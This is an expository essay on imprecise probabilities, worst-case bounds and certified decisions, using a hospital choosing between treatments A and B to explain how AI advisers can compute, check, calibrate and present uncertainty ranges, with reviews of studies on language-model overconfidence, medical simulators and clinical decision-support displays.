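Bet A has a positive expected gain if the probability of rain is below 60%, and bet B has one if it is above 40%. Since the person's range extends below 40% and above 60%, many theories of imprecise probability let them reject either bet, and therefore both, even though they know from the start that accepting both guarantees $5.

A strict rule would avoid this result. For example, the person could act on the midpoint, 45%, and accept both bets. Elga objects that if the evidence is too vague to support a probability of exactly 45%, it should also be too vague to make a $100 bet on rain worth exactly $45. A third kind of rule links the choices, so that anyone who rejects bet A must plan to accept bet B. But for someone who cares only about money, bet B offers the same possible gains whether or not they were offered bet A, so Elga sees no reason why the earlier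 offer should matter.

Elga concedes in *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp* that this argument fails against one rule, choosing the option with the highest minimum expected gain. A person who uses this rule and looks ahead sees that if they reject bet A, they will also reject bet B and end up with $0. If they accept bet A, they will also accept bet B, because that turns a possible loss into a certain gain of $5. They therefore accept both.

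Other philosophers think Elga's assumptions about rational choice are too strong. A simpler response is to judge whole plans, as Wald judged decision rules. Rejecting both bets gains $5 less than accepting both, whatever the weather, so that plan is dominated. A hospital can judge whole plans by publishing a protocol and following it. The risk of passing up a sure gain is more serious with an AI adviser that answers each question separately and keeps no record of its earlier answers. If it twice told a hospital that either choice was reasonable, the hospital could turn down two options that would have been safe together.

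The midpoint objection is also weaker against the hospital. The hospital compares midpoints because it wants to limit regret, and with a different aim it would use a different figure. So when it chooses B because B's range has the higher midpoint, it isn't claiming that B's survival rate is 59%.

Even if Elga is right about belief, his conclusion doesn't determine what an adviser should report. He allows that two perfectly rational people with the same evidence may hold different exact probabilities. So an adviser with its own exact probability might still report the range of probabilities that reasonable users could hold, because the users have to make the choice.

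### Evidence that widens the range

Learning something can make a probability less precise, which philosophers call dilation. Suppose a large trial has shown that exactly 60% of patients survive on a drug. A new blood test is positive for half of all patients, but the trial did not record it, so nobody knows how it relates to survival. If all the positive patients survive, 20% of the negative ones do, and the reverse is also possible. A patient's chance of survival on the drug is therefore 60% before the test and anywhere from 20% to 100% after it, whichever result comes back.

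This seems odd, because the doctor knows in advance that either result will widen the range. The wider range can also change treatment. Suppose the alternative saves 50% of patients, whatever their test result. Without the test, the doctor prescribes the drug. With it, a doctor who applies maximin to each patient compares 20% with 50% and prescribes the alternative to everybody. Survival falls by 10 points, so the doctor would do better to refuse the test, even if it is free. Elga notes that the rule that avoids the problem with the two bets has this defect, since it sometimes requires a person to pay to avoid relevant information.

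A separate range for each patient omits part of what the doctor knows. The drug can't save only 20% of the positive patients and also only 20% of the negative ones, because it saves 60% on average. If the doctor compares rules for the whole group, prescribing the drug to everyone guarantees saving 60% of patients, and prescribing the alternative guarantees saving 50%. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* notes more generally that a range only summarises a set of probabilities and loses information. Bradley, who favours imprecise probabilities, also defends them against the dilation objection.

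An adviser can reduce this danger by reporting how the ranges are related. For the blood test, it would add that the two groups' survival rates must average 60%. Without that information, personalised ranges could lead a careful doctor to a worse choice than the trial's single figure would.

### Scoring a range

No version of the Brier score can always reward honest reporting when forecasters may give a range instead of a single probability. A forecast of 40% to 60% is symmetrical around 50%, so its penalty should be the same whether or not the event happens. A forecast of exactly 50% has a penalty of 0.25 either way. If the range has a penalty of 0.25 or more, a forecaster who honestly holds it never gains by reporting it instead of 50%. If it has a smaller penalty, someone who believes that the probability is exactly 50% gains by reporting the range.

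Critics take this as evidence against imprecise probabilities. It would be a serious problem for a forecasting tournament that ranks people by one number. But a range can be tested in other ways. If an adviser gives 1,000 independent events a probability of 40% to 60%, about 400 to 600 of them should happen. A range of 0% to 100% would always pass this test, so the examiner must also reward narrower ranges and decide by how much.

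No score can test a range that comes from missing data, such as −48 to +52, so the hospital has to check the arithmetic and assumptions behind it. The single figure of 20 points can't be scored either, so the ease of scoring probabilities is no advantage for this question.

### Recommendations with a guarantee

The third format, a guaranteed recommendation, gives the hospital an action to take. *Certified Decisions* (Andrews and Chen, 2025; revised October 2026) pairs a recommended action with an upper limit R on its loss. The method must produce limits, called certificates, that hold in at least a share 1 − α of repeated samples, for example 95% when α is 0.05.

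To produce a guaranteed recommendation, the analyst computes a 95% confidence set of states of nature, finds each action's largest loss within that set, and recommends the action for which this loss is smallest. That smallest value is the certificate, an upper limit on the loss from the recommended action. Andrews and Chen prove that this method can match or improve on the certificates from any other method. The proof takes any certified recommendation and collects the states in which its loss is within the limit. Because the limit holds 95% of the time, those states form a 95% confidence set. Applying the method to that set gives a limit no higher than the original.

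For the hospital, the loss is the share of patients who die. Before allowing for sampling error, at least 42% of patients survive on A and at least 24% on B. Subtracting 1.96 standard errors from each survival figure gives upper limits on the death rate of about 61% for A and 79% for B. The certified recommendation is therefore A, with a limit of about 61%.

If loss is defined as regret instead, the same records lead to a recommendation of B, with a limit of about 51 points. The guarantee is equally valid under both definitions. A hospital given only the recommendation and the limit might not realise that another definition of loss would reverse the advice, so the adviser has to state the definition it used.

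A certificate is most useful to someone with a safe alternative. Suppose losses run from 0 to 1 and the default action has a known loss C. The decision maker adopts the recommendation only when R is at most C. When the limit holds, the loss is at most C, whether or not the decision maker adopts the recommendation. When it fails, which happens with probability at most α, the loss could be as high as 1. Therefore

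expected loss ≤ (1 − α) × C + α × 1 = C + α(1 − C)

With C = 0.2, the expected loss is at most 0.24 when α = 0.05 and at most 0.208 when α = 0.01. The hospital's old treatment, which saves 35% of patients, has a loss of 0.65. Since A's limit of 0.61 is lower, the hospital can switch to A, and its expected loss under this rule is at most about 0.67.

The guarantee covers all uses of the method, including those in which the decision maker keeps the default, so it doesn't mean that 95% of adopted recommendations will be good. A worthless adviser could meet the definition by reporting a limit of 1 in 95% of cases and, in the other 5%, recommending a disastrous action with a limit of 0. With C = 0.2, the decision maker would keep the default 95% of the time and lose 1 the rest of the time, for an average loss of exactly 0.24. Every recommendation they adopted would be disastrous. A buyer should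 therefore also ask how often adopted recommendations stay within their limits.

Andrews and Chen mention a test of the analyst's good faith. The analyst could sell insurance that pays $1 whenever the loss exceeds the limit, at a price of α dollars. An honest analyst would expect to lose nothing by selling it. The test is attractive for companies that sell AI advice, but it works only if someone can observe the loss. If the hospital gives everyone A, it can count the deaths but can't observe its regret, which depends on what would have happened if it had chosen differently.

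The definition of loss also determines how cautious the advice is. In the trial with 500 patients on each treatment, B led by 5 points with a standard error of 3.1. If the loss is the survival given up by switching from A, the best certified rule adopts B only when its lead exceeds 1.645 standard errors, or just over 5 points, so the hospital would keep A. That rule is a one-sided significance test and has the same weakness as other such tests for choosing treatments. If the loss is regret, the hospital would choose B based on the usual 95% interval, which puts a limit of about 1 point on the regret.

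A decision maker can also consider a certificate alongside their own expectations. Andrews and Chen consider someone who cares about both the worst case and what they expect to happen, and who expects recommendations to turn out better than their limits. Unless concern about the worst case leads this person to reject every recommendation, they should always adopt one whose limit is at most C. When the limit is somewhat above C, they should adopt the recommendation with a probability that falls as the limit rises, and beyond a certain point they should never adopt it.

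### Guarantees for individual patients

Kiyani and colleagues earlier proved a similar result for predictions about individual cases. They consider a user who wants the outcome to be at least as good as some stated level in, say, 98% of cases, and wants that level to be as high as possible on average. For this user, a set of possible diagnoses is as useful as probabilities, provided the set suits the decision. The user then picks the action with the best worst-case outcome across the diagnoses in the set.

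One test used chest X-rays, with four possible conditions and four possible actions. Each combination of condition and action had a value from 0 to 10. The values for two of the conditions show how the methods differ when the probability is 70% for healthy and 30% for COVID-19.

| Action | Value if normal | Value if COVID-19 | Average | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No action | 10 | 0 | 7.0 | 0 |
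| Antibiotics | 2 | 3 | 2.3 | 2 |
| Quarantine | 2 | 10 | 4.4 | 2 |
| More testing | 4 | 8 | 5.2 | 4 |

A doctor who maximises the average value takes no action, but one who is given only the set "normal or COVID-19" orders more tests. In the experiment, the first approach had the highest average value but resulted in no action for over 60% of COVID-19 patients. The method of Kiyani and colleagues, set to a 2% error rate, lowered that share to below 10% and reduced the average value by less than 5%.

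A supporter of probabilities could say that the table's values are wrong. If missing a case of COVID-19 is a disaster, its value should be well below 0. With a value of −10, taking no action would average 4.0, and the doctor who maximises the average would also order more tests. This reply is correct, but it depends on getting the values right, and Kiyani and colleagues used AI to help construct theirs. The set-based method protects against errors in the value assigned to a disaster, as long as the table ranks the actions correctly in the worst case.

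These guarantees concern diagnoses, which later tests can confirm. They don't extend to the outcome of a treatment that a patient never received.

### Neighbourhoods and language models

A certificate can settle some arguments about what evidence shows. In the Creating Moves to Opportunity experiment, researchers helped low-income families in the Seattle area move to neighbourhoods where children seemed likely to earn more as adults. They used noisy estimates to choose roughly the top third of neighbourhoods. One later analysis found that the chosen neighbourhoods were better on average than those where such families lived, but another found too little evidence to place even one neighbourhood in the top third with confidence.

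Andrews and Chen show that the two analyses differ in where they assume families move. The first assumes that families spread evenly over the chosen neighbourhoods. The second allows them all to move from the best neighbourhood outside the list to the worst one on it. Between these extremes, Andrews and Chen vary the share of the chosen neighbourhoods over which families must spread, and otherwise assume the worst possible destinations. Using the actual starting points of families who receive housing vouchers, they can certify a benefit if the share is at least 45%. This threshold is a breakdown point, which a housing official can compare with how widely families actually spread. In the experiment, families moved to 46 of the 132 neighbourhoods, or about 35%, and at that share the certified gain is slightly below zero.

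Andrews and Chen's other application is choosing which language model should answer a stream of questions. Arena, a public leaderboard, scores models by asking users which of two answers they prefer. On 24 August 2026 it listed 394 models, with Claude Fable in first place. Every method Andrews and Chen tried recommended Claude Fable, and the certified scores differed by at most 4 points. Among the 218 non-proprietary models, every method recommended Kimi K3.

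The format mattered once they included prices. They estimated from market data that users would pay about $9.24 more per million tokens (the pieces of text that models process) for 100 extra points. Among the non-proprietary models, GLM 5.3 then had the highest estimated value, but its estimate was much less precise than Mimo 2.5's. Methods that certify the apparent winner had to recommend GLM 5.3, while methods free to choose the model with the best guarantee recommended Mimo 2.5, with a higher guaranteed value.

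A buyer who maximises expected value would still pick GLM 5.3. The guarantee also covers only sampling error in users' votes. A hospital that chose its adviser this way would learn which model people prefer in general conversation, but not whether that model gives sound treatment advice.

### The probability of an AI catastrophe

Forecasts of whether AI will cause human extinction combine most of these difficulties. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in a 2024 essay that the probabilities in these forecasts are too unreliable to guide policy. A forecaster can base a probability on how often similar events have happened, on a theory of how the event would come about, or on personal judgement. Narayanan and Kapoor see no suitable past events and no adequate theory for extinction caused by AI, so they think forecasters have only judgement to rely on.

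Estimates of the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 differ widely. In a 2022 tournament organised by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median estimate was 3% among AI specialists and 0.38% among superforecasters, people with an excellent record on earlier forecasting questions.

Forecasters' scores on other questions give little help in choosing between their estimates of extinction risk. If each of many rare events has a true chance of 0.38%, a forecaster who always says 3% has an expected Brier score only 0.0007 worse than one who says 0.38%. A forecaster who says 60% when the true chance is 70% incurs about 15 times that penalty. Someone could therefore exaggerate rare risks eightfold and still have an excellent record. If extinction happened, nobody would be left to score the forecasts of it.

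One reply is that a government can't avoid relying on some probability. For example, a hypothetical safety measure might cost 0.5% as much as a catastrophe would and halve the chance of it. The measure is worth its cost if that chance is above 1%, so a government that rejects it acts as if the chance were lower, even if nobody states a figure. On this view, an explicit estimate is better than a hidden one because critics can challenge it.

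Another reply is that people, and now AI systems, that have forecast well on many political and economic questions may also judge unfamiliar risks better than others do. This is possible, but Alexander, who is enthusiastic about AI forecasters, says researchers still need to learn how these systems' success declines on less conventional questions. A question about an unprecedented event over the next century is much less like those in forecasting tournaments than a question about next month's election is.

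Reporting a range would show the disagreement, but it wouldn't settle the policy, because the ends of the range need as much justification here as a single probability does. With a range of 0.38% to 3%, minimax regret favours the invented measure, since the largest regret is 1% of the cost of the catastrophe from rejecting it and 0.3% from adopting it. However, the ends of that range are medians from two groups of people, and the true probability may lie outside it. If the government instead assumed nothing and used 0% to 100%, the same criterion would favour any measure that halved the risk for less than a quarter of the cost of the catastrophe. Few people would spend that much merely because nobody could rule the danger out.

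Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that make sense across a range of risk estimates and that help even if the risk is negligible. A government can adopt such policies without settling the probability, because they are better than inaction in every scenario it considers. But their advice doesn't help with a measure like the invented one, which is worthwhile if the risk is 3% and wasteful if it is 0.38%. People who think the risk is high believe some of the most important measures are like this. The dispute over those measures is about whether the risk exceeds 1%, and no forecaster has a track record showing they can tell.

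## Obtaining intervals from AI systems and checking them

An AI adviser can give a range that seems plausible, or it can run code that computes bounds from the records and a stated assumption. Only a computed range shows how much uncertainty the hospital's missing outcomes create. Machine-learning software rarely produces one, because it usually drops incomplete records or fills in the missing values.

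### What machine learning does with missing data

Suppose a system has to estimate what share of the hospital's 1,000 patients would have survived if all of them had taken A. Deletion uses only the 700 who did. Weighting uses the same 700 but counts some more heavily, so that their ages and test results match those of the whole group. Imputation predicts how each of the other 300 would have fared on A and treats the predictions as data. These methods normally assume that outcomes are missing at random among patients with the same recorded characteristics. If the records contain no characteristics, each method gives 60%, the survival rate among the 700.

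Dominitz and Manski describe a kind of imputation in which one neural network generates values and another learns to distinguish them from real ones. Training pushes the generated values to resemble the recorded ones. This is a flaw if the missing values differ from the recorded ones, as they would if doctors kept B for healthier patients.

Dominitz and Manski also quote a 2021 survey of the field by Emmanuel and colleagues. According to the survey, it is usually impossible to handle data that are not missing at random, and many researchers find it easiest to assume that their data are missing at random. "Impossible" is too strong, since worst-case bounds work without that assumption.

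### Whether AI can find better assumptions than people

Dominitz and Manski use missing data to question the prospect of superintelligence, meaning AI that far outperforms people. In their view, listing the states of nature realistically takes intelligence, but solving the mathematical problem that follows takes only computation, which they don't count as intelligence however fast it is. They expect AI systems built on current machine learning to be no better than people at finding credible assumptions about missing data.

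One of Dominitz and Manski's reasons is the field's faith in large numbers of variables. In 2001 the statistician Leo Breiman advised researchers to add variables to predictive models instead of removing them. Dominitz and Manski reply that prediction gets harder as the number of variables grows, unless the true relationship consists of simple pieces that each involve only a few variables, which is itself an assumption. They see the same mistake in the belief that recording enough characteristics will make outcomes missing at random. They also complain that machine-learning researchers pay more attention to the quantity of data than to its quality. They concede that companies may have unpublished methods, and that a different form of AI might one day find an approach nobody can now imagine.

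Some machine-learning research uses bounds, although they found none. In *Causal Falsification of Digital Twins*, Cornish, Taufiq and colleagues (2026) compute bounds from hospital records without assuming anything about how doctors chose treatments, and they cite several related papers. Kallus and Zhou also use bounds in their work on treatment rules. But people chose the assumptions in all this work, so it does not answer the main argument.

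Recent AI systems can do part of the job. *CausalDS* (Leban, Saarinen and Sun, 2026) tested twelve AI models on invented research problems, each with a story, a dataset and a hidden model that generated the data. In one story, a subsidy encourages farmers to irrigate, but soil permeability, which nobody measured, affects both irrigation and erosion. Without further assumptions, a system cannot determine the average effect of irrigation on erosion from the data, so it should decline to give a number for that effect.

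All twelve models worked out from the stories which variables affect which. They differed much more in judging whether the data could identify an effect. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra did best. On an exam modelled on real research, it passed 96% of the tasks that had a plain right or wrong answer, including those where the right answer was to decline. Some models correctly answered nearly every question where the data could identify the effect, but declined only about half of those where it could not.

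In these tests the story states the assumptions, and the model has to work out what follows. Dominitz and Manski doubt that AI can choose the assumptions well, but their argument is mostly about models trained to predict outcomes. A language model can also read a hospital's prescribing guidelines and the research on similar drugs, and suggest that doctors probably kept B for healthier patients. Dominitz and Manski report no comparison between people and machines at choosing assumptions.

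A hospital could run such a trial by randomly offering B to patients who would normally get A. Beforehand, it could ask its doctors and several AI systems how far those patients' survival on B might differ from the 80% in the records. Over many such trials, the better adviser would be the one whose limits were narrow and still contained the result. Without that evidence, the hospital should judge an AI system's assumption by the reasons given for it, as it would a doctor's.

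### How well language models state intervals

The easiest way to get an interval from a language model is to ask for one, and researchers can check the interval when they know the true value. In *LLMs are Overconfident*, Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues (2025) tested models this way with FermiEval, a set of estimation questions from a school science competition, such as how many pennies would cover Pennsylvania. The answers are powers of ten, in this case 10 to the 13th.

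In a test of small models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, intervals that should have contained the answer 99% of the time did so 65% of the time on average. Asking for a higher confidence level made little difference. The intervals from OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini contained the answer 63% of the time when the target was 90%, and 64% when it was 99%.

Epstein and colleagues then applied a conformal adjustment, widening every interval by a margin learned from separate questions with known answers. This restored 99% coverage. They also computed an interval score, for which lower is better:

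interval score = width + (2/α) × distance by which the interval misses the truth

For a 99% interval, α is 0.01, so the score penalizes a miss by one power of ten as much as 200 powers of ten of extra width. The adjustment therefore improved the score despite widening the intervals. The paper's headline figure of a 54% cut matches the result for GPT-4o-mini, while the average over the three models was 59%.

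The researchers' suggested explanation is that a model draws on only part of the range of possible answers each time it is asked. If that is right, a user could get a wider interval by asking the same question many times, then taking a lower end near the lowest one given and an upper end near the highest.

Hobor, Brcic and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs*, gave eleven larger and newer models a harder test. They wrote 400 questions about population statistics, such as what percentage of Germans are extremely conscientious, with 100 each on personality traits, American health, health in other countries, and jobs. They calculated the answers from raw data, so a model could not recall a published figure. The models had to give an estimate and a 95% interval for each question, and nine of them answered at up to three levels of reasoning effort.

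Coverage ranged from 9% to 44%. Larger models did better, with 43% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 10% for the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. More reasoning made the intervals wider relative to the estimates but did not reliably improve coverage or accuracy, although it helped some models. For example, the typical error of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 fell from 71% of the true value at low reasoning effort to 39% at medium effort. On American health questions, the models' median estimate was 18%, while the true median was 40%.

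Conformal adjustment brought coverage close to 95% in most cases but made the intervals much wider. The correction factor was typically between 2 and 5. The researchers describe this as widening the intervals 2 to 5 times, but under their formula each adjusted interval reaches that many original widths on each side of the estimate, which makes it 4 to 10 times as wide. They recommend using at least 15 questions with known answers for each model and subject. For a 95% guarantee, the usual formula needs at least 19, because with fewer it gives an infinitely wide interval.

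In a small follow-up, web search raised the median error of Claude Sonnet 4.5 by 140% and that of Gemini 3 Pro by 77%. GPT-5.2, the weakest of the four models compared, seemed to improve with search, but the difference could be due to chance.

Results are better for forecasts of events in the news. *QuantSightBench* (Qin and Andriushchenko, 2026) tested eleven models on 1,000 numerical questions, such as how large the 2025 shortfall in the world's silver supply would be. The models could search about 320,000 earlier news articles. The models' 90% intervals contained the answer between 62% and 79% of the time, and Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest coverage. Newer models generally did better than older ones from the same company. Coverage was above 80% for most models when the answer was between 1 and 10, and below 65% for most when it was above 100,000.

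In this study, more reasoning usually did help. The table shows the coverage of 90% intervals.

| Model | Low effort | Medium effort | High effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 77.1% | 78.4% | 76.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 65.4% | 69.7% | 72.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 69.9% | 71.4% | 72.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 63.1% | – | 65.0% |

The gains are small compared with the distance to 90%, so a user who wants reliable intervals still has to correct them afterwards.

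Newer models are still overconfident. Leban and colleagues asked models for 95% intervals around estimated effects, and on both exams the intervals contained the true effect less than 95% of the time. About three-quarters of the misses were intervals centred near the true effect but too narrow. On the harder exam, GPT-6 Astra did best on right-or-wrong tasks but ranked fourth overall because of its intervals.

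A user can check for overconfidence without knowing the right answers. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) reports tests in which models rated their confidence in each of four options. Only one option could be right, so the ratings should have added up to 100%. The average total was between 198% and 315%, depending on the method, when the researchers presented the options as the model's own answers, and between 135% and 243% when they presented them as the user's. The hospital could ask its adviser separately for a patient's chance of surviving and chance of dying, and distrust both figures if the sum is far from 100%.

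### Ranges from several versions of one model

Researchers can also obtain a range without asking the model for one, by comparing the probabilities that several versions of the model give to the same answer. In *Credal Large Language Models for Semantic Commitment under Uncertainty*, Manchingal, Nikolenko and Cuzzolin (2026) train five adapters for one language model. An adapter is a small set of extra weights that changes the model's answers while the original weights stay fixed. Each adapter is trained with different settings on a different random resample of the same data. An answer's lower and upper probabilities are the smallest and largest that any adapter gives it.

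The model gives a single answer only if that answer's lower probability is above every other answer's upper probability. Otherwise it returns every answer whose upper probability is at least as high as the highest lower probability.

| Diagnosis | First adapter | Second adapter | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart failure | 40% | 50% | 40% to 50% |
| Pneumonia | 35% | 45% | 35% to 45% |
| Asthma | 25% | 5% | 5% to 25% |

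The model drops asthma because 25% is below 40%. It returns both heart failure and pneumonia because their ranges overlap, even though every adapter ranks heart failure first. This makes the rule stricter than a unanimous vote.

When answers are free text, the adapters cannot generate every possible reply. The method groups the generated replies by meaning and adds the total probability of all other replies to each meaning's upper probability. Similarly, a worst-case upper bound on survival counts every missing patient as a survivor.

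Manchingal and colleagues tested the method on three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, small by current standards. On multiple-choice questions, the models committed to an answer 73% to 91% of the time and were right in 89% to 98% of those cases. On questions about a passage of text, they committed 31% to 48% of the time. This rate fell to between 4% and 8% when the researchers swapped in a different passage, which is what a user would want. Averaging the five adapters' probabilities often gave similar accuracy, but it requires someone to choose the minimum probability at which the model answers.

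The ranges have no guaranteed coverage. Five adapters represent only a few of the possible ways to train the model, so the ranges tend to be too narrow. The adapters also share the same original model, so they can all repeat its errors.

### Why none of these is an identified set

Suppose someone trains five adapters on the hospital's records to predict survival on A. All five learn from the 700 patients who took A, so their estimates might run from 58% to 62%, while the identified set runs from 42% to 72%. The hospital can calculate the identified set with simple arithmetic. To reproduce it with adapters, someone would have to train one on records in which the other 300 patients also took A and died, and another on records in which those 300 took A and survived.

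A language model can state a range without deriving it from the records. If the adviser wrote "42% to 72%", the hospital would need to know whether the adviser had computed those bounds or guessed them.

Conformal adjustment cannot close this gap, because it needs cases with known answers. If the hospital learned a correction from the patients who took A and applied it to the others, it would assume that the adviser's errors are similar in both groups.

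### Having the system compute the bounds

Leban and colleagues found that failures in running tools and code were the smallest source of error. Models made most of their reasoning mistakes when deciding whether the data could identify an effect. The hospital should therefore let code do the arithmetic and focus on the assumptions itself.

The system should begin by naming the missing quantities. For the hospital, these are the share of the 300 patients on B who would have survived on A, and the share of the 700 patients on A who would have survived on B. "Possible confounding" is too vague, because nobody can bound it. The patient counts must add up to 1,000, including any patients who left before anyone recorded an outcome.

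The hospital can check this step by changing the problem and seeing whether the answer changes correctly. The system should report that only sampling error remains if it is given a complete randomised trial. If it is instead given records from two doctors with different prescribing habits, it should report that the average effect on all patients is still uncertain. A common mistake in CausalDS was to claim that an instrumental variable like these prescribing habits settles the average effect.

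Next, the system states its assumption as a limit on the missing quantities and gives a reason. The system might write, "Patients on A would have survived on B at a rate within 15 points of the observed 80%, because mild and severe cases differed by 15 points in an earlier study." A doctor can open that study and dispute the figure. The hospital should ask for the limit before giving the system the survival figures, so that the system cannot choose a limit to suit a conclusion. The hospital can also repeat the request with the names of the two treatments swapped throughout the documents. If the limits are not swapped too, something other than the evidence has influenced them.

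The system then writes code to compute the bounds, and the hospital runs it on cases with known results.

| Test of the code | Correct result for the effect of B over A |
|---|---|
| No assumption | −48 to +52 points |
| Missing and observed survival rates equal | +20 points |
| Labels A and B exchanged, no assumption | −52 to +48 points |
| A looser limit | A range at least as wide as before |
| Simulated patients with both outcomes known | A range that contains the true effect whenever the assumption holds |

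For the last test, the system invents 100,000 patients with an outcome on each treatment, hides one outcome per patient, and runs the code on the remaining data. The sample should be large so that sampling error has little effect on the result.

After that, the system varies the assumption. Let dA be the limit for A's missing outcomes and dB the limit for B's. For limits in the range the hospital would consider, B stays ahead as long as

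0.3 × dA + 0.7 × dB < 0.2

When the two limits are equal, this gives the breakdown point of 0.2. A doctor can also use the formula to try any other pair of limits. With limits of 0.3 for A and 0.1 for B, the sum is 0.16 and B is still ahead. If the limits are reversed, the sum is 0.24 and that conclusion no longer holds.

A breakdown point is easy to verify because the hospital can ask the system for an example. At a limit of 0.2, the system should list an outcome for each of the 1,000 patients under each treatment. These outcomes should fit the records and give 660 survivors whichever treatment everyone takes. The hospital should also run the code at a limit just below 0.2 and confirm that the range excludes zero.

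The system should report the worst-case range of −48 to +52 points, the range of +5 to +35 points under the 15-point limit, and the breakdown point, which is 0.2 before accounting for sampling error and about 0.15 after. It should attach the code so that a colleague or a different AI system can recompute every figure from the records.

CausalDS gives credit for declining to answer when an effect is not identifiable, so it does not test this procedure. An adviser that declined to answer the hospital's question would withhold the useful finding that B is ahead unless the two groups of patients differ by 20 points or more. A better test for advisers would compare the bounds they report with the correct ones.

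### Testing a medical simulator with bounds

Bounds can also expose errors in a system that gives only point estimates. Cornish and colleagues first released a method for doing this in 2023 and apply it to digital twins, simulations that predict how a real process will respond to different actions. For example, a digital twin of a patient might predict blood pressure after a dose of a drug.

Suppose a simulator predicts that 80% of the hospital's patients would survive if all of them took A. The records put the figure between 42% and 72%, so unless sampling error explains the gap, the simulator is wrong, however doctors chose between A and B. A prediction of 65% would pass the test, but the truth could still be 45%. Records like these can therefore rule out a simulator, but Cornish and colleagues show that certifying one would require an assumption about how doctors chose treatments, or data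 from a randomised trial.

The test is harder when treatment continues over several hours, because few patients receive any particular sequence of doses. Suppose 90 of 100 patients get a first dose of fluids. An hour later, 40 of the 90 still have low blood pressure, and 36 of those 40 get a second dose. The other 50 have recovered their blood pressure, and only 2 of them get a second dose. In total, 38 of the 100 patients get both doses, so the bounds on the average result of two doses cover 62% of the possible range.

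Cornish and colleagues get narrower bounds by asking about a smaller group, such as patients whose blood pressure would still be low after the first dose. The 10 patients who never got the first dose may or may not belong to this group. The researchers proved that the bounds remain valid if the analyst includes all such patients and assumes the worst case for them. The group then has 50 patients, 36 of whom received both doses, and the bounds cover 28% of the possible range.

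The researchers tested the Pulse Physiology Engine, an open-source simulator of the human body, against the records of 11,677 patients with sepsis at a Boston hospital. They looked at the first four hours of intensive care and at doses of fluids and of drugs that raise blood pressure. They used 5% of the patients to choose 1,442 hypotheses about the simulator's predictions of 14 measurements, such as heart rate and blood sodium, and tested them on the rest. They rejected a hypothesis only if the confidence interval for the simulator's average lay entirely beyond the confidence limit on the bound. They also corrected for the number of tests, so that the chance of any false rejection was at most 5%.

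According to the paper's text, Pulse failed on 10 of the 14 measurements, but the table lists nine, with 85 rejections in total. Manski's original bounds, which ignore what happens to patients between doses, produced only 21 rejections for the same nine measurements. Pulse's values were consistently too low for blood chloride and skin temperature, and too high for sodium and glucose. A developer could use this to decide what to repair, and a doctor could use it to decide which outputs to ignore.

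Comparing the simulator directly with the records would have been misleading. In one case the researchers show for blood bicarbonate, the simulator's average was close to that of the patients who received the treatment, yet the bounds proved it wrong. In another, the two averages were further apart, but the simulator could still have been right. The patients who receive a treatment may differ from the rest, so a simulator can match their outcomes and still be wrong about what the treatment would do for everyone.

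These measurements have no natural limits, so the researchers cut off values below the 20th percentile and above the 80th. The rejections therefore concern averages of the trimmed values. They apply to patients like those in the records, which date from 2001 to 2012, and to Pulse as the researchers set it up, including their sorting of doses into 25 combinations.

The hospital can use the same test on an AI adviser that predicts survival under each treatment. The hospital needs only the adviser's predictions for a group of patients whose records it holds, not access to the model's weights or reasoning.

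## Presenting intervals to clinicians, patients and policymakers

Once the hospital has its bounds, someone has to explain them to doctors and patients, and existing clinical software offers few models to copy.

### What clinical software shows now

*Risk and Uncertainty Communication in Deployed AI-based Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Gray, Page and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 130 tools that were in clinical use, had been tested in practice or were open to the public. Of these, 90 expressed some uncertainty about their output, but 68 of those gave only a probability, such as a 70% risk. The review names just six that put a confidence interval around a probability or score.

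Even a single probability can be unclear. One tool gave a test case a 30.9% result for sleep apnoea. According to Gray and colleagues, this could mean that 31% of similar patients have the condition, that the patient has it on 31% of nights, or that it affects 31% of the patient's time asleep. Many tools also sort patients into groups such as "high risk". Only 35 of the papers describing such tools explained how they did so, and 17 of those used an arbitrary cutoff, which may be unrelated to the risk at which treatment becomes worthwhile. Only one of the 130 tools had been tested to see how an explicit "unsure" result affected decisions.

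Miller's *Clinical AI that is more honest about what it doesn't know* describes CURA, a newer method that trains clinical language models to report more uncertainty when they are more likely to be wrong. It improved calibration on five prediction tasks. This could help a hospital decide which cases a clinician should review, but it doesn't settle what the clinician should see. There is little sign that practice has changed much. *Artificial Intelligence and the Expanding Universe of Cardio-Oncology*, a review of AI for heart damage caused by cancer treatment, found that very few published models report the uncertainty of their predictions.

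### A display for an intensive care unit

HEART is an exception. Nourani, Nguyen and colleagues designed this software with clinicians and AI specialists over 16 months, for a unit that treats patients after heart and chest surgery (*The HEART Interface*, 2026). It estimates each patient's risk of complications such as stroke and kidney failure, but missing data can make these estimates very uncertain.

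An overview of the unit shows coloured labels for each patient's main risks, from yellow for moderate to red for high. A separate page for each patient marks every estimated risk with a dot and its confidence interval with a line through the dot. If the interval crosses from one risk category into another, the bar has a dashed border. The overview normally hides minimal risks, but it shows one if the risk might be moderate.

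Suppose moderate risk starts at 30% and a patient's blood test is missing. The patient's stroke risk is 20% if the result would be normal and 40% if it would be abnormal. A display with a single estimate of 25% would hide the possibility that the risk is moderate. HEART's rule would show that possibility with a dashed border, and a doctor could then order the test. The border helps most when the boundary between categories matches a decision, such as whether to start a drug. Because the border would look the same for an identified set as for a confidence interval, staff also need a label that explains where the uncertainty comes from.

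Barry, Purdue and colleagues (2026) interviewed 14 staff in a unit of this kind in November 2023 for *Needs and barriers of healthcare teams to implement real-time AI*, a study by some of the same researchers. Staff already had too many alarms, and those who suggested a threshold for new alerts put it between 75% and 100%. One surgeon asked for confidence intervals, while another warned that too wide a range "just becomes too much".

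These thresholds suit alarms but not treatment decisions. If a drug is worth giving at a 15% risk, a system that alerts doctors only when the risk reaches 75% will miss most of the patients who need it. A display that doctors consult when they choose treatments can show the lower risks without adding more alarms.

Nourani and colleagues evaluated HEART in an expert walkthrough, in which specialists try out the design. This can reveal confusing features, but only a trial could show whether the display improves treatment.

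### Trust in numbers that come with a range

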